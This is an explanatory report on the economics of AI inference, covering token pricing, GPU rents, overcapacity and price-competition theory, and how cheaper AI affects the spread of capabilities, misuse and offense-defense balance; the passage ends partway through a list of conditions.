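# Overcapacity, Inference Price Wars and the Spread of AI Capabilities

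## How AI inference is produced, priced and sold

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce answers. Companies sell it by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of a word. During 2026, the average price buyers paid for tokens fell, while the cost of renting the graphics processors (GPUs) that produce them rose.

It is odd for token prices to fall while GPU rents rise, because GPU time is the largest cost of making a token. Rising rents also conflict with a common explanation of the price cuts, which attributes them to the data-centre building boom. Roytburg's *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026) describes how companies such as CoreWeave finance data centres before they have tenants. If enough companies do this, the result could be overcapacity, meaning more computing capacity than buyers will use at prices that cover its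 full cost. Overcapacity should make GPUs cheaper to rent. Yet SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a market in the spring of 2026 with months of future capacity already booked, and EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that rents were still climbing. Understanding how the two prices can move in opposite directions requires knowing how a token is made and who charges whom for it.

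### The supply chain

A chip maker such as Nvidia sells GPUs to the owner of a data centre. The owner may be a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google), or a smaller company such as CoreWeave that mainly rents out GPUs. A model developer trains the model. An inference host runs the model on GPUs that it owns or rents and sells the output to users, sometimes through a marketplace. A user may be a person typing a question or a company whose software sends thousands of requests an hour.

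OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their main models private, so only they and the cloud companies they authorise can sell access. Developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish theirs, so anyone with the hardware can host these open-weight models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 hosts on the marketplace OpenRouter in early 2025 and 90 by the end of that year, most of them serving open-weight models. Some developers, however, let a host prepare a model before its public release in return for 15 to 30 per cent of the revenue the host later earns from it, according to *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure*, an August 2026 analysis by Galaxy, an investor with stakes in the sector.

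OpenRouter gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account and charges a 5.5 per cent fee on credit purchases. Its default routing also increases price competition. When several hosts offer the same model, it divides requests among them by weighting each host by one over the square of its price, so a host that halves its price quadruples its weight.

Some companies fill several of these roles at once. Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains models and sells their output. Its divisions do not pay each other market rent, so published GPU rental prices are a much better guide to the costs of hosts that rent their hardware than to Google's.

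### Four kinds of token, and several ways to pay

A host that charges by use counts input tokens (the text a customer sends), output tokens (the text the model returns), reasoning tokens (intermediate working that some models produce before they answer) and cached tokens (input the host has already processed and stored). Output costs more than input because a model can process all the input in parallel but must generate its answer one token at a time, and the hardware has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for every new token.

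Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates the difference in processing time between input and output tokens in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), using a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs running Moonshot's model Kimi K2.6. If 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, its idealised formulas show that the rack needs about 100 milliseconds to read all 800,000 input tokens and about 918 milliseconds to write the 100,000 output tokens. List prices only partly reflect this gap. Galaxy found seven hosts that all charged $0.95 per million input tokens and $4.00 per million output tokens for this model. Demirer and colleagues describe a price scale with reasoning tokens at the top, because they take extra computing and memory, and cached tokens at the bottom, because the host looks up stored results instead of recomputing them.

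Cached input, at the cheap end of that scale, matters more than it used to. Software agents work through a task in many steps and resend nearly the same text at each step, with a little added. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that such work now dominates commercial inference traffic, and that in its data the host could draw more than 95 per cent of the input from its cache. At the Kimi prices above, an agent's request with 25,000 input and 1,000 output tokens costs 2.8 cents without caching, an average of $1.07 per million tokens. If 90 per cent of the input comes from the cache, and the host charges a tenth of the usual input price for it (an assumed discount), the average drops to $0.33 with no change in list prices. A fall in the average price buyers paid may therefore reflect a change in what they bought, so this report uses separate names for the list price and the average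 price paid.

Metered access of this kind is mainly for businesses and programmers. A host may charge half as much for the same tokens if the buyer will wait up to 24 hours, Galaxy notes. Most individuals pay a monthly subscription or nothing. A subscriber's price per token depends on use, so a $20 subscription works out to $2 per million tokens for someone who uses ten million and $20 per million for someone who uses one million. The company can also change how much use a subscription includes without changing its price. Subscription prices have mostly stayed the same, according to Epoch AI, while Anthropic has cut the amount that subscribers may use at peak hours. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* points out that, for subscribers, the posted token price is the price of use beyond their allowance. Ornn sells computing price data, and Galaxy is one of its investors.

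Free tiers ration access by means other than price, usually limits on use. Hosts also compete by offering free access, and Demirer and colleagues found that some offered popular open-weight models for free. Charging by the token may be temporary. According to Roytburg, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told investors in September 2026 that she would like business customers to pay for completed work.

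### What a million tokens cost to make

The basic sum needs three numbers:

cost per million tokens = hourly rent × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a GPU's possible output that somebody uses. At full utilisation, a GPU that rents for $3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second makes 3.6 million tokens an hour, at a cost of about $0.83 per million. At 40 per cent utilisation it makes 1.44 million for the same rent, and the cost rises to $2.08 per million. The rent is realistic for Nvidia's widely used H100 chip. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) also reports a median advertised rate of $3.53. The output figure is only illustrative, since output varies greatly with the model and the chip.

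In Galaxy's example, a host that pays $2.74 an hour, produces 1,000 tokens a second and sells them at $0.90 per million earns $0.50 an hour at full use, loses $1.12 at half use and breaks even at 85 per cent. Real hosts do better, with reported gross margins of 45 to 50 per cent, because they get more tokens from each GPU, hold cheaper long-term leases or charge more for speed. Ornn's estimates for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, show how much the level of use affects costs on actual hardware. On an H100, the computing cost was $0.27 per million output tokens at full use and $0.64 in a base case closer to live service. On the older A100, the figures were $0.12 and $0.29, although Ornn combined measurements from different set-ups to make that comparison.

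### Why busy machines are cheap machines

Hosts raise output chiefly by batching, which means processing many users' requests together. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the simplest version, for one GPU and short texts:

GPU-seconds per token = the larger of (p × N) ÷ (b × M) and (2 × N) ÷ C

Here N is the number of parameters in the model, p the number of bytes per parameter, M the speed at which the GPU reads its memory, C the number of arithmetic operations it performs per second, and b the batch size, or the number of requests handled together. The first term is the time spent fetching parameters. One fetch serves the whole batch, so doubling the batch size halves the fetch time per token. The second term is the time spent on arithmetic, which the GPU must do separately for each token. The terms are equal when b = p × C ÷ (2 × M). Below that batch size,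 the GPU spends most of its time waiting on memory, so serving an extra request costs almost nothing. Larger batches save nothing further and slow down every request.

For the Kimi rack, Epoch AI's formulas give about 109,000 output tokens a second with 100 users and about 667,000 with 870, where the gains from adding users stop. The rack costs the same in both cases, so the cost per token falls to about a sixth. Actual machines produce fewer tokens, and after comparing its model with 111 benchmark runs, Epoch AI cut its best estimate for a full rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The gains also stop at fewer users when inputs are longer, at about 130 users with 25,000 input tokens per request instead of 8,000.

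Energy per token can similarly fall merely because a fixed amount of energy is spread over more tokens, with no reduction in the total, according to *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026).

A host cannot always fill its batches, because requests arrive unevenly and customers dislike waiting. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) criticises popular cost calculators for assuming full or nearly full utilisation, when the same GPU running the same model has quite different costs at 10 requests a second and at 200. Faster service also costs more, because it means smaller batches. Galaxy cites one model that sells on the same hardware for $0.56 per million tokens at 50 tokens a second and for $4 at 125.

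Ornn reports that 18 to 22 hosts offer the same popular open-weight models on OpenRouter, so each may get only a fraction of the traffic. If a host with half-empty batches attracts more requests by cutting its price, its cost per token also falls. Cutting prices can therefore make sense even when GPUs are scarce across the market, so a price cut is weak evidence of a general surplus.

### Building and running

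Most of the money is spent before the first token is sold. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion and its annual operating cost at $0.9 billion. The model spreads the up-front cost over the life of the equipment and adds a charge for capital, which brings the total to about $8.5 billion a year. Operating costs are only about a tenth of that. If the $3 rent in the earlier example were divided the same way, about 32 cents would cover operation, or 9 cents per million tokens at full use.

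An owner with idle GPUs gains from any sale above that lower figure, although sales at such prices would never pay for the building. A host on a three-year lease is in much the same position because it owes rent whether or not customers come, but a host that rents by the hour can return the GPU.

The full cost depends partly on an estimate of how long the servers will last. In the same model, the annual cost is about $13 billion if they last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven. Two analysts who disagree about server life can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same price covers full cost, which is the test for overcapacity.

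The same arithmetic can explain the puzzle of 2026 without overcapacity. If the rent in the example rises by a fifth, to $3.60, while better chips and software double output to 2,000 tokens a second, the cost per million tokens falls from $0.83 to $0.50. Something like this has been happening. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in raw computing capacity, which implies about 1.8 times as much inference from each unit of computing. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, far faster than any plausible surplus of chips could explain. Thinner margins, more caching and a shift towards smaller models would also lower the average price, even if no data centres were idle.

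### The chain of claims

The argument linking the building boom to the spread of AI capabilities has four steps. Companies that build in competition create spare capacity, which lowers token prices. Lower prices widen access to capable models, and wider access changes how much people benefit from AI, how much they misuse it, and how secure the leading developer's position is. The security of that position matters to safety if that developer means to use its lead to make AI safer.

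Any one of these steps can fail even if the others hold. For example, rival companies can all add capacity without creating a surplus if demand grows as fast as supply. GPU rental prices and occupancy rates are the most direct evidence of whether there is a surplus, but occupancy counts every rented GPU, including any that customers leave idle. Company filings show how much firms have spent and committed to spend.

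Owners of any spare capacity may use it to train new models instead of selling tokens. Token prices can also fall without a surplus, so price records alone cannot identify the cause. Economic theory suggests that a surplus should lower both hardware rents and token prices, whereas better software can lower token prices while rents hold steady or rise. The cause affects how long cheap access will last. Prices lowered by a surplus may recover once demand catches up or weak firms close, but a more efficient way to run a model remains available.

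Cheaper tokens widen access only for people who were kept out by price. A student with a free account gains nothing directly from a lower metered rate, and neither does someone in a country where the provider offers no service. Marketplace data can show how much more existing customers buy after a price cut, but usage limits, lists of supported countries and other terms of access may be a better guide to everyone else's access.

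Field trials measure the benefit of access to an AI tool by giving it to some people and not to others. Misuse experiments apply the same design to harmful tasks or safe substitutes for them, and the useful comparison is with what people can do with a web search. Neither kind of study usually varies the price. Case reports show that somebody misused a model, but they rarely show how many others tried and failed, or would have succeeded without it. Evidence about the leader's position comes from tests that date when rivals reach the same performance, and from financial accounts that show whether lower prices reduce the income that pays for the leader's research.

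## What economic theory predicts about price competition with spare capacity

How far competition pushes a price down depends on how much the sellers can supply. In 1838, the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot modelled producers who each choose how much to sell and accept the price that clears the market. Joseph Bertrand objected in 1883 that sellers choose prices. If two sellers offer the same product and every buyer goes to the cheaper one, each gains by slightly undercutting the other. Even with only two sellers, the price therefore falls to marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit.

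The two accounts give very different prices. Suppose two companies rent out identical GPUs, each GPU costs them $1.50 an hour in total, and the price at which customers will rent every GPU on offer is $6 an hour minus $1 for every thousand GPUs. The price settles at $3 an hour in Cournot's version and falls to $1.50 in Bertrand's.

### Scarce and ample capacity

Bertrand assumed that the cheaper seller can serve every customer. Francis Edgeworth dropped that assumption in 1897. If the cheaper seller runs out of capacity, the remaining customers have to go to the more expensive one, who then has less reason to match the lower price.

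Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, combined these ideas in a game with two stages. Two companies first decide how much capacity to build. Each then sees what the other has built and names a price. By that point the money spent on capacity is gone, and in the simplest version serving a customer costs nothing more. Applied to the GPU example, their formulas give these results:

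| GPUs each company owns | Hourly price | Hourly revenue per GPU owned |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 2,000 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 3,000 | varies between $0.75 and $1.50 | $0.75 |
| 6,000 | zero | zero |

With 2,000 GPUs or fewer each, both companies charge the highest price at which every GPU is rented. Neither gains from cutting its price, because it has no spare GPUs to rent out. With 3,000 each, no single price is stable. A company with idle GPUs gains by undercutting its rival, but once prices are low enough, it earns more by letting the rival fill up and charging the remaining customers a higher price. Both companies therefore vary their prices unpredictably. Doubling the total stock from 3,000 GPUs to 6,000 cuts each GPU's earnings by three-quarters, to half of its full cost. When either company could serve the whole market alone, Bertrand's result holds again and the price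 falls to the cost of serving a customer, which is zero here.

Of two competing companies, the one with more GPUs tends to charge the higher price, even though it has more machines to fill. The smaller company prices more aggressively because it has more to lose from being the more expensive seller.

Companies that foresee a price war build less. At a cost of $1.50 per GPU-hour, each company in the example builds 1,500 GPUs and the price is $3, exactly as Cournot's model predicts. In this model, then, rivalry in building does not by itself create overcapacity without some further cause, such as a demand forecast that turns out too high or a motive for building that has little to do with rental income.

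Kreps and Scheinkman did not intend their game to describe any real industry, and they noted that real competition has more than two stages. They also reported colleagues' conjecture that uncertain demand would change the result dramatically, and left it for others to settle. The result also depends on their rule for which customers get the cheaper seller's limited supply. According to a summary in a bachelor's thesis by Roerade, Davidson and Deneckere (1986) found that Cournot's outcome is unlikely and that competition tends to be fiercer, with companies of unequal size charging different prices.

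### The price of an idle GPU

The zero in the example is nearly right for AI, because electricity is the main cost an owner can avoid by leaving an installed GPU idle. An H100 chip draws 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.4 with its share of the server and cooling, according to *Unit Economics*, an online guide to inference costs. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the chip and its cooling cost about $0.08 an hour to run, or about $0.14 with the chip's share of the server. The hourly rental price in February 2026 was $2.83, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by IntuitionLabs. An owner with no other customer therefore gains from any rent above 3 to 5 per cent of the usual price. At the example's output of 1,000 tokens a second, that is 2 to 4 cents per million tokens, compared with 79 cents at full rent.

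Prices for ordinary servers have less room to fall than prices for GPU servers, because capital, which an owner cannot recover by switching the machine off, makes up less of their cost. *GPU Cloud Economics Explained* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) puts the monthly cost of an H100 server at $7,025 for capital and $1,871 for hosting, compared with $301 and $220 for a server without GPUs. Capital is thus 79 per cent of the cost of the H100 server and 58 per cent of the cost of the ordinary one.

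Owners still have good reason not to cut every price to the cost of electricity. Suppose an owner rents out 900 of its 1,000 GPUs at $2.83. If it has to charge everybody the same, filling the last hundred raises profit only if the new price stays above about $2.56, because the 900 existing customers get the discount too. If it can sell the last hundred separately, for instance as capacity it can take back at short notice, almost any price is worth accepting. A small surplus should therefore appear in short-term offers and discounts for work that can wait well before it affects standard rates.

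When capacity is scarce, price depends instead on what the keenest buyers will pay. In the shortage of 2026, SemiAnalysis described customers competing to pay $14 an hour for short-term use of Nvidia's newer B200 on Amazon's cloud. Electricity for a B200 costs about 20 cents an hour at the rate above. Such prices can fall quickly, as they did in an earlier H100 boom. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* describes rents dropping by at least 40 per cent a year, although Nvidia's marketing had projected $4 an hour for four years.

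### Many hosts, one model

Hosts of the same open-weight model closely resemble the sellers in Bertrand's model. They run identical parameters, a marketplace lists their prices side by side, and new hosts can join easily. Patel and Nishball call capital the only real barrier to entry for GPU clouds, and a host that rents its GPUs needs even less capital. Newcomers have a reason to enter as long as the token price exceeds the cost of renting GPUs and running the model. For a host that rents by the hour, the rent is part of marginal cost, so competition should push its token price towards the rent divided by the number of tokens it can produce and sell.

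A host with better software can keep a margin. If serving a million tokens costs it 50 cents and costs the next-cheapest host 60, it can charge just under 60 and still win the business. Its margin can't exceed the gap between its own cost and the second-lowest cost.

The evidence only partly fits the theory. Demirer and colleagues found that hosts changed the prices of open-weight models in 5.5 per cent of weekly observations, compared with 1.8 per cent for closed models. Weighted by use, the figures were 10.5 and 0.9 per cent. One would expect frequent changes under active price competition. But hosts also charged very different prices for the same open-weight model, in some cases with a standard deviation 1.7 times the mean, whereas Bertrand's argument leads to a single price. Faster hosts charged more, which explains some of the spread. The unstable prices that Kreps and Scheinkman derive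 for moderate spare capacity could also explain some of it, so one cannot identify the cause from uneven prices alone.

### How a closed model keeps a margin

The developer of a closed model, whose parameters are private, controls who may sell it. A competitor can offer something similar, but some customers will prefer the original even at a higher price. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) represents a buyer's benefit from a model as

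θ × ln K − p + ε

where K is the model's capability, p is the token price and ε is the buyer's individual taste. A large θ means that buyers will pay much more for a more capable model. For a seller with capacity to spare, the textbook result for demand of this kind is

price − marginal cost = μ ÷ (1 − s)

where s is the seller's market share and μ is the spread of tastes, measured in money. If μ is 50 cents per million tokens, a developer with a fifth of the market charges about 63 cents above cost and one with half the market charges $1 above cost. Between hosts of the same open-weight model μ is close to zero, and so is the markup. The paper adds limits on inference capacity, which keep markups up even when price competition is intense.

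Demirer and colleagues found open-weight models about 90 per cent cheaper than closed models with similar test scores, yet closed models handled most of the tokens. Either the tests don't measure some qualities that buyers care about, or buyers pay for things such as reputation, privacy and support. Both would let a closed developer charge more than cost.

### Separating customers by how much they value AI

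A seller with some market power would like to charge each customer according to what the service is worth to them, but it cannot see that value. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, study how a single seller should design its plans in this situation. Each buyer has many tasks, and extra tokens help less and less on any one of them. Under their assumptions a single number sums up the buyer. For a buyer whose tasks are all equally valuable, it is

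θ = w × s^(1 − σ)

Here θ measures the buyer's overall demand, w is the value of each task, s is the number of tasks relative to the largest buyer, and σ is lower when extra tokens lose their usefulness faster. (Both s and θ had different meanings in the previous formulas.) If σ is 0.5, a law firm with a quarter as many tasks as a call centre, each worth twice as much, has the same θ and chooses the same plan.

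The seller then has to stop large buyers from choosing plans meant for small ones, so it makes the smaller plans less generous than they would be if everyone paid marginal cost. When θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the seller profits most by giving a buyer at θ the quantity that would be efficient for a buyer at 2θ − 1. The buyer at 1 gets the efficient quantity, the buyer at 0.75 gets the efficient quantity for a buyer at 0.5, and the seller turns away everyone below 0.5. In the later version of this work, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, buyers pay for a budget and draw on it at prices equal to marginal cost. The seller makes its profit on access to the budget, so it can post a low price per token and still earn a healthy margin.

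Bergemann and colleagues consider how a closed leader changes its menu when many hosts sell a weaker open-weight model at marginal cost. Buyers with low θ use the weaker model, while buyers with high θ get the same offer from the leader as before. Buyers in between might leave the leader or split their work between the two models, so the leader offers them enough tokens that they no longer want to buy any from the hosts. It has to offer them more as the hosts' costs fall. Cheaper GPUs for open-weight hosts can therefore lower a closed developer's effective prices, most of all for mid-range customers, even if the developer has no spare capacity.

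Businesses that buy metered access from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google mostly pay a single price per token, with no menu of plans to choose from. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a research summary from the Toulouse School of Economics, interprets this as a sign that the companies put growth ahead of short-term profit. It also reports that the price of performance at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 fell by about 90 per cent in 16 months. Falling costs could produce the same decline, so it is weak evidence that the companies are putting growth first.

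### Selling below cost

Some companies may go further and sell at a loss. The simplest motive is to win customers who will pay more later. Suppose a company loses $120 attracting each customer and then earns $10 a month from them. If 5 per cent of customers leave each month, the average customer stays for 20 months and brings in $200, so the loss pays off. If 15 per cent leave each month, the average customer stays for less than seven months and brings in about $67, which doesn't cover the loss.

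It is hard to say which case is closer to the AI market. The consultancy BCG says that customised models, rules on where data may be stored and support contracts make switching harder. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of the firms using Microsoft's Azure cloud relied on one model in any given month. On OpenRouter, however, the leading model usually kept its place for only a few months. Most early use of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from customers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and little from customers of other companies' models, which suggests some loyalty to a developer, though not to any one model. A host that has paid to attract customers has much less protection against losing them in a marketplace where they can change host through the same account.

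A developer may also accept losses to collect data about what people ask and where its model fails. The data helps only if the terms of service let the company use it and the company trains its own models, so a host that only runs other companies' models gains little.

The third motive is to drive rivals out or deter them from entering. Economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1982 that a large company may rationally fight an early entrant at a loss to deter later ones. But the strategy is profitable only if prices can rise again afterwards without drawing rivals back. That looks unlikely for open-weight hosting, since a new host can rent GPUs and download the same parameters as soon as margins recover. It is more plausible for frontier models, where a rival that loses its income may be unable to pay for its next training run.

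Nor is a price below a host's current average cost always a loss, since extra requests can fill half-empty batches.

### When cheaper tokens increase spending

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient use of coal had led Britain to burn more of it. Whether the same happens with AI depends on price elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each one per cent fall in price. If elasticity is a constant e, then

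quantity = k × price^(−e)

spending = price × quantity = k × price^(1 − e)

where k is the size of the market. When e is above one, the exponent 1 − e is negative and spending rises as the price falls. When e is below one, spending falls. At exactly one it stays the same.

Take a market that buys 100 trillion tokens at $1 per million, for a total of $100 million. After the price halves to 50 cents:

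| Elasticity (e) | Tokens bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 174 trillion | $87 million |
| 1.0 | 200 trillion | $100 million |
| 1.2 | 230 trillion | $115 million |

Even with an elasticity of 0.8, people use far more AI after a large fall in price. Growth in token use therefore does not establish the paradox, and neither does growth in spending if demand is rising for other reasons, such as better models. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity just above one for individual hosts, but the figure for the whole market should be lower because some of a host's new customers come from its competitors.

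Jevons was concerned with use of the resource, which for AI means GPU-hours and electricity. The effect on GPU-hours depends on why the price fell. If the price halves because each GPU produces twice as many tokens, GPU-hours change in the same proportion as spending, falling 13 per cent at an elasticity of 0.8 and rising 15 per cent at 1.2. If the price halves because sellers accept thinner margins, each token needs as much computing as before, so GPU-hours rise by 74 per cent even at 0.8. The condition that e must exceed one for resource use to rise therefore applies only when the price falls because of efficiency gains.

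### Telling a surplus from other causes

These results lead to different expectations for GPU rents, depending on what has made tokens cheaper:

| Cause of lower token prices | GPU rental price | GPUs standing idle | Hosts' margin over rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | falls | more | little change |
| More tokens per GPU | rises if e is above one, falls if below | fewer if e is above one, more if below | little change once rivals catch up |
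| Thinner margins or deliberate losses | steady or rising | fewer | falls |

The table assumes that nothing else changes and that hosts rent their GPUs at market rates.

Comparing rents with token prices can therefore test for a surplus. If rents rise while token prices fall, a general surplus is a poor explanation for the fall. The test is less conclusive if both decline, because a surplus could explain that, but so could efficiency gains in a market where elasticity is below one.

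A fall in chip rents does not by itself show overcapacity. An older chip loses value when a better one arrives, so rents should be compared for a fixed amount of computing. The starting rent may also include a scarcity premium. IntuitionLabs gives an H100 rent of $6.62 an hour for late 2023, so the later figure of $2.83 is a fall of 57 per cent. Patel and Nishball estimated in 2023 that even a relatively poor operator, borrowing at 13 per cent interest, could run an H100 for about $1.53 an hour in total. On those numbers, the fall removed most of the premium but left the rent above full cost, whereas overcapacity would require a rent below it.

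Studies that split the decline in token prices into separate causes can miss a surplus. *The Price of Progress* (2025) takes the price decline for open-weight models, whose hosts have little market power, and divides out the improvement in hardware. It attributes the rest, about a threefold fall each year, to better algorithms. It then compares closed with open-weight models to estimate the effect of shrinking margins. If hosts were selling idle capacity cheaply, this method would count the discount as algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the algorithmic factor for one science test as 3.22 a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75, which is wide enough to include such a discount.

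Knowing when the trend changed does not settle the cause either. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds a statistically significant break in May 2024, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek set off a price war, and interprets it as a shift from price cuts driven by technology to cuts driven by competition. But either idle machines or a willingness to accept lower margins could explain why companies competed harder. Cheaper tokens alongside rising GPU rents would count against a surplus, but H100 rents were also falling over that period.

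## What theory predicts about misuse and safety when AI gets cheaper

Falling costs put capable models within reach of more people, a few of whom will want to do harm with them. They also let the biggest spenders build better models than before. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. Both follow from one relationship:

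p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the money spent on training a model, f_h converts dollars into computing operations, f_a converts operations into performance, and p is the model's performance. Cheaper hardware improves f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Together, these improvements can cut training costs very quickly. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

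### Who can afford a capability, and when

Suppose a new capability costs $1 million when it first becomes possible, and that cost then falls tenfold each year. A leading developer can spend $1 million, a small group $10,000 and an individual $100.

| Year | Cost of the capability | Who can afford it | First-year cost of what $1 million now buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | developer | $1 million |
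| 1 | $100,000 | developer | $10 million |
| 2 | $10,000 | developer and group | $100 million |
| 3 | $1,000 | developer and group | $1 billion |
| 4 | $100 | all three | $10 billion |

The third column shows the access effect, and the last column shows the performance effect. By the time the individual can afford the capability, the developer has moved on to one that would have cost $10 billion at the start. Pilz and colleagues conclude that big spenders will usually reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones, first, even as older capabilities spread.

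In general, the follower's delay in years is

log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly factor by which the cost falls)

The small group has a hundredth of the developer's budget, so it can match the developer's model after two years if the cost of training a given model falls tenfold a year, or after 4.2 years if it falls threefold. The group falls further behind if the developer's budget grows and its own does not. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020 and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, so spending nearly tripled each year. At that rate, if the cost of a given model falls tenfold a year, the group's delay in matching the developer's newest model grows by almost half a year each year.

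The leader's advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so further spending improves them little while everyone else catches up. But in trading or litigation, a slight edge over an opponent can be worth a great deal.

The example assumes that budgets stay fixed, that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves. In practice, developers keep many of their advances secret, which lengthens the delay. If a model's parameters are stolen or published, the delay can end immediately. Money is also only one of the barriers to causing harm. An attacker may need skill, equipment or materials that get no cheaper, and most people who gain access do not want to attack anyone.

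### From training a model to running one

Pilz and colleagues mainly study the cost of training, whereas a price war over tokens changes the cost of inference. Someone who uses a model through a free account or a metered service never had to pay for its training. The table therefore applies to inference only when a task needs a lot of it, for example because the model must reason at length or try thousands of approaches. If one such task takes $1 million worth of tokens today, each row can be read as the cost of doing the task once. If a single short answer is enough, it already costs only a few cents, and a tenfold price cut hardly matters.

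Cheaper inference mainly affects how many attempts people can afford. If an attempt uses 20 million tokens at $1 per million, it costs $20, and if one attempt in a hundred succeeds, each success costs $2,000 on average. At a tenth of the token price, each success costs $200, so an attacker with $10,000 can expect 50 successes instead of five. But if every attempt also requires $5,000 of laboratory work, saving $18 on tokens hardly matters. A lower price also doesn't help the attacker if the model cannot do the task or reliably refuses. Cheap tokens should therefore increase misuse most where the whole attack takes place on computers and failed attempts cost little, as with fraud or the search for software flaws.

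The risk of misuse depends on who controls a model as well as on its price. A developer that sells access to a closed model can block users and add safeguards later. Pilz and colleagues note that publishing the parameters gives up that control permanently, although it also lets independent researchers examine the model. An open-weight model that is fairly expensive to run may therefore be more useful to an attacker than a cheaper closed one.

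If overcapacity halved GPU rents, a dollar would buy twice as much computing. If training costs were already falling tenfold a year, the same formulas suggest that this would bring each date in the table forward by about 0.3 years, or less than four months. This one-time gain would disappear if rents recovered. Most of the spread of capabilities in the example would happen without any surplus.

### Using the delay

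The time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability gives people a chance to prepare. Policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks easier and that current defences are inadequate, but rejects the conclusion that governments should try to indefinitely prevent such capabilities from spreading.

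Toner's argument depends on whether a policy aims to control the most advanced models or a fixed level of capability. Training the most advanced model takes a huge cluster of chips, which a government can hope to track. But a model needs a fixed level of capability to help a novice hack a power grid, and the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. Controls would become more invasive and less effective.

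The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, and were enforceable to some degree because weapons need enriched uranium. A file of model parameters has no such physical bottleneck, so its spread is harder to control. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, add that restricting diffusion gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They recommend also reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of diffusion.

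Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new capabilities into defensive software before attackers get them, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. Many of these measures involve no AI. Toner offers them as sketches and warns that they do not come from an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open equivalents of their most advanced models, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, for instance through trials of how much a model helps novices. In the table's example, the buffer lasts two years if a cost of $10,000 counts as wide availability. A reliable warning six months before the capability appears extends it to two and a half years. If somebody publishes an equally capable model after eight months, the remaining time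 is lost, whatever it would have cost others to train their own.

The strategy can fail if the buffer is shorter than the time needed to rebuild a country's defences. Toner accepts this, and is pessimistic about a world where several new threats arrive within a few years. A new technique could also make already widespread models much better at hacking, without warning. Toner does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because societies have no comparable experience of adapting to them.

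### When more investment helps the defender

Cheaper AI is available to defenders too. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. Their simplest example concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has discovered and the defender has not. If a system has N flaws, and the two sides search at random and independently, the expected number of zero-days is

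min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

where A and D are the numbers of flaws that the attacker and the defender find. With 100 flaws and equal effort, the results are:

| Flaws found by each side | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender each put little effort into searching for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching gives the attacker more to exploit. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker has little left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

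The same price cut can therefore help either the attacker or the defender. Suppose cheaper tokens let both find ten times as many flaws. If each found five before the price cut, the number of zero-days rises from 4.75 to 25. If each found ten, it falls from nine to zero. If only the attacker uses the cheaper tokens, finding 100 flaws instead of ten while the defender still finds ten, the number rises from nine to 90.

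Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together sufficient for the pattern:

- A defender who fully covers one point of attack can hold it.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
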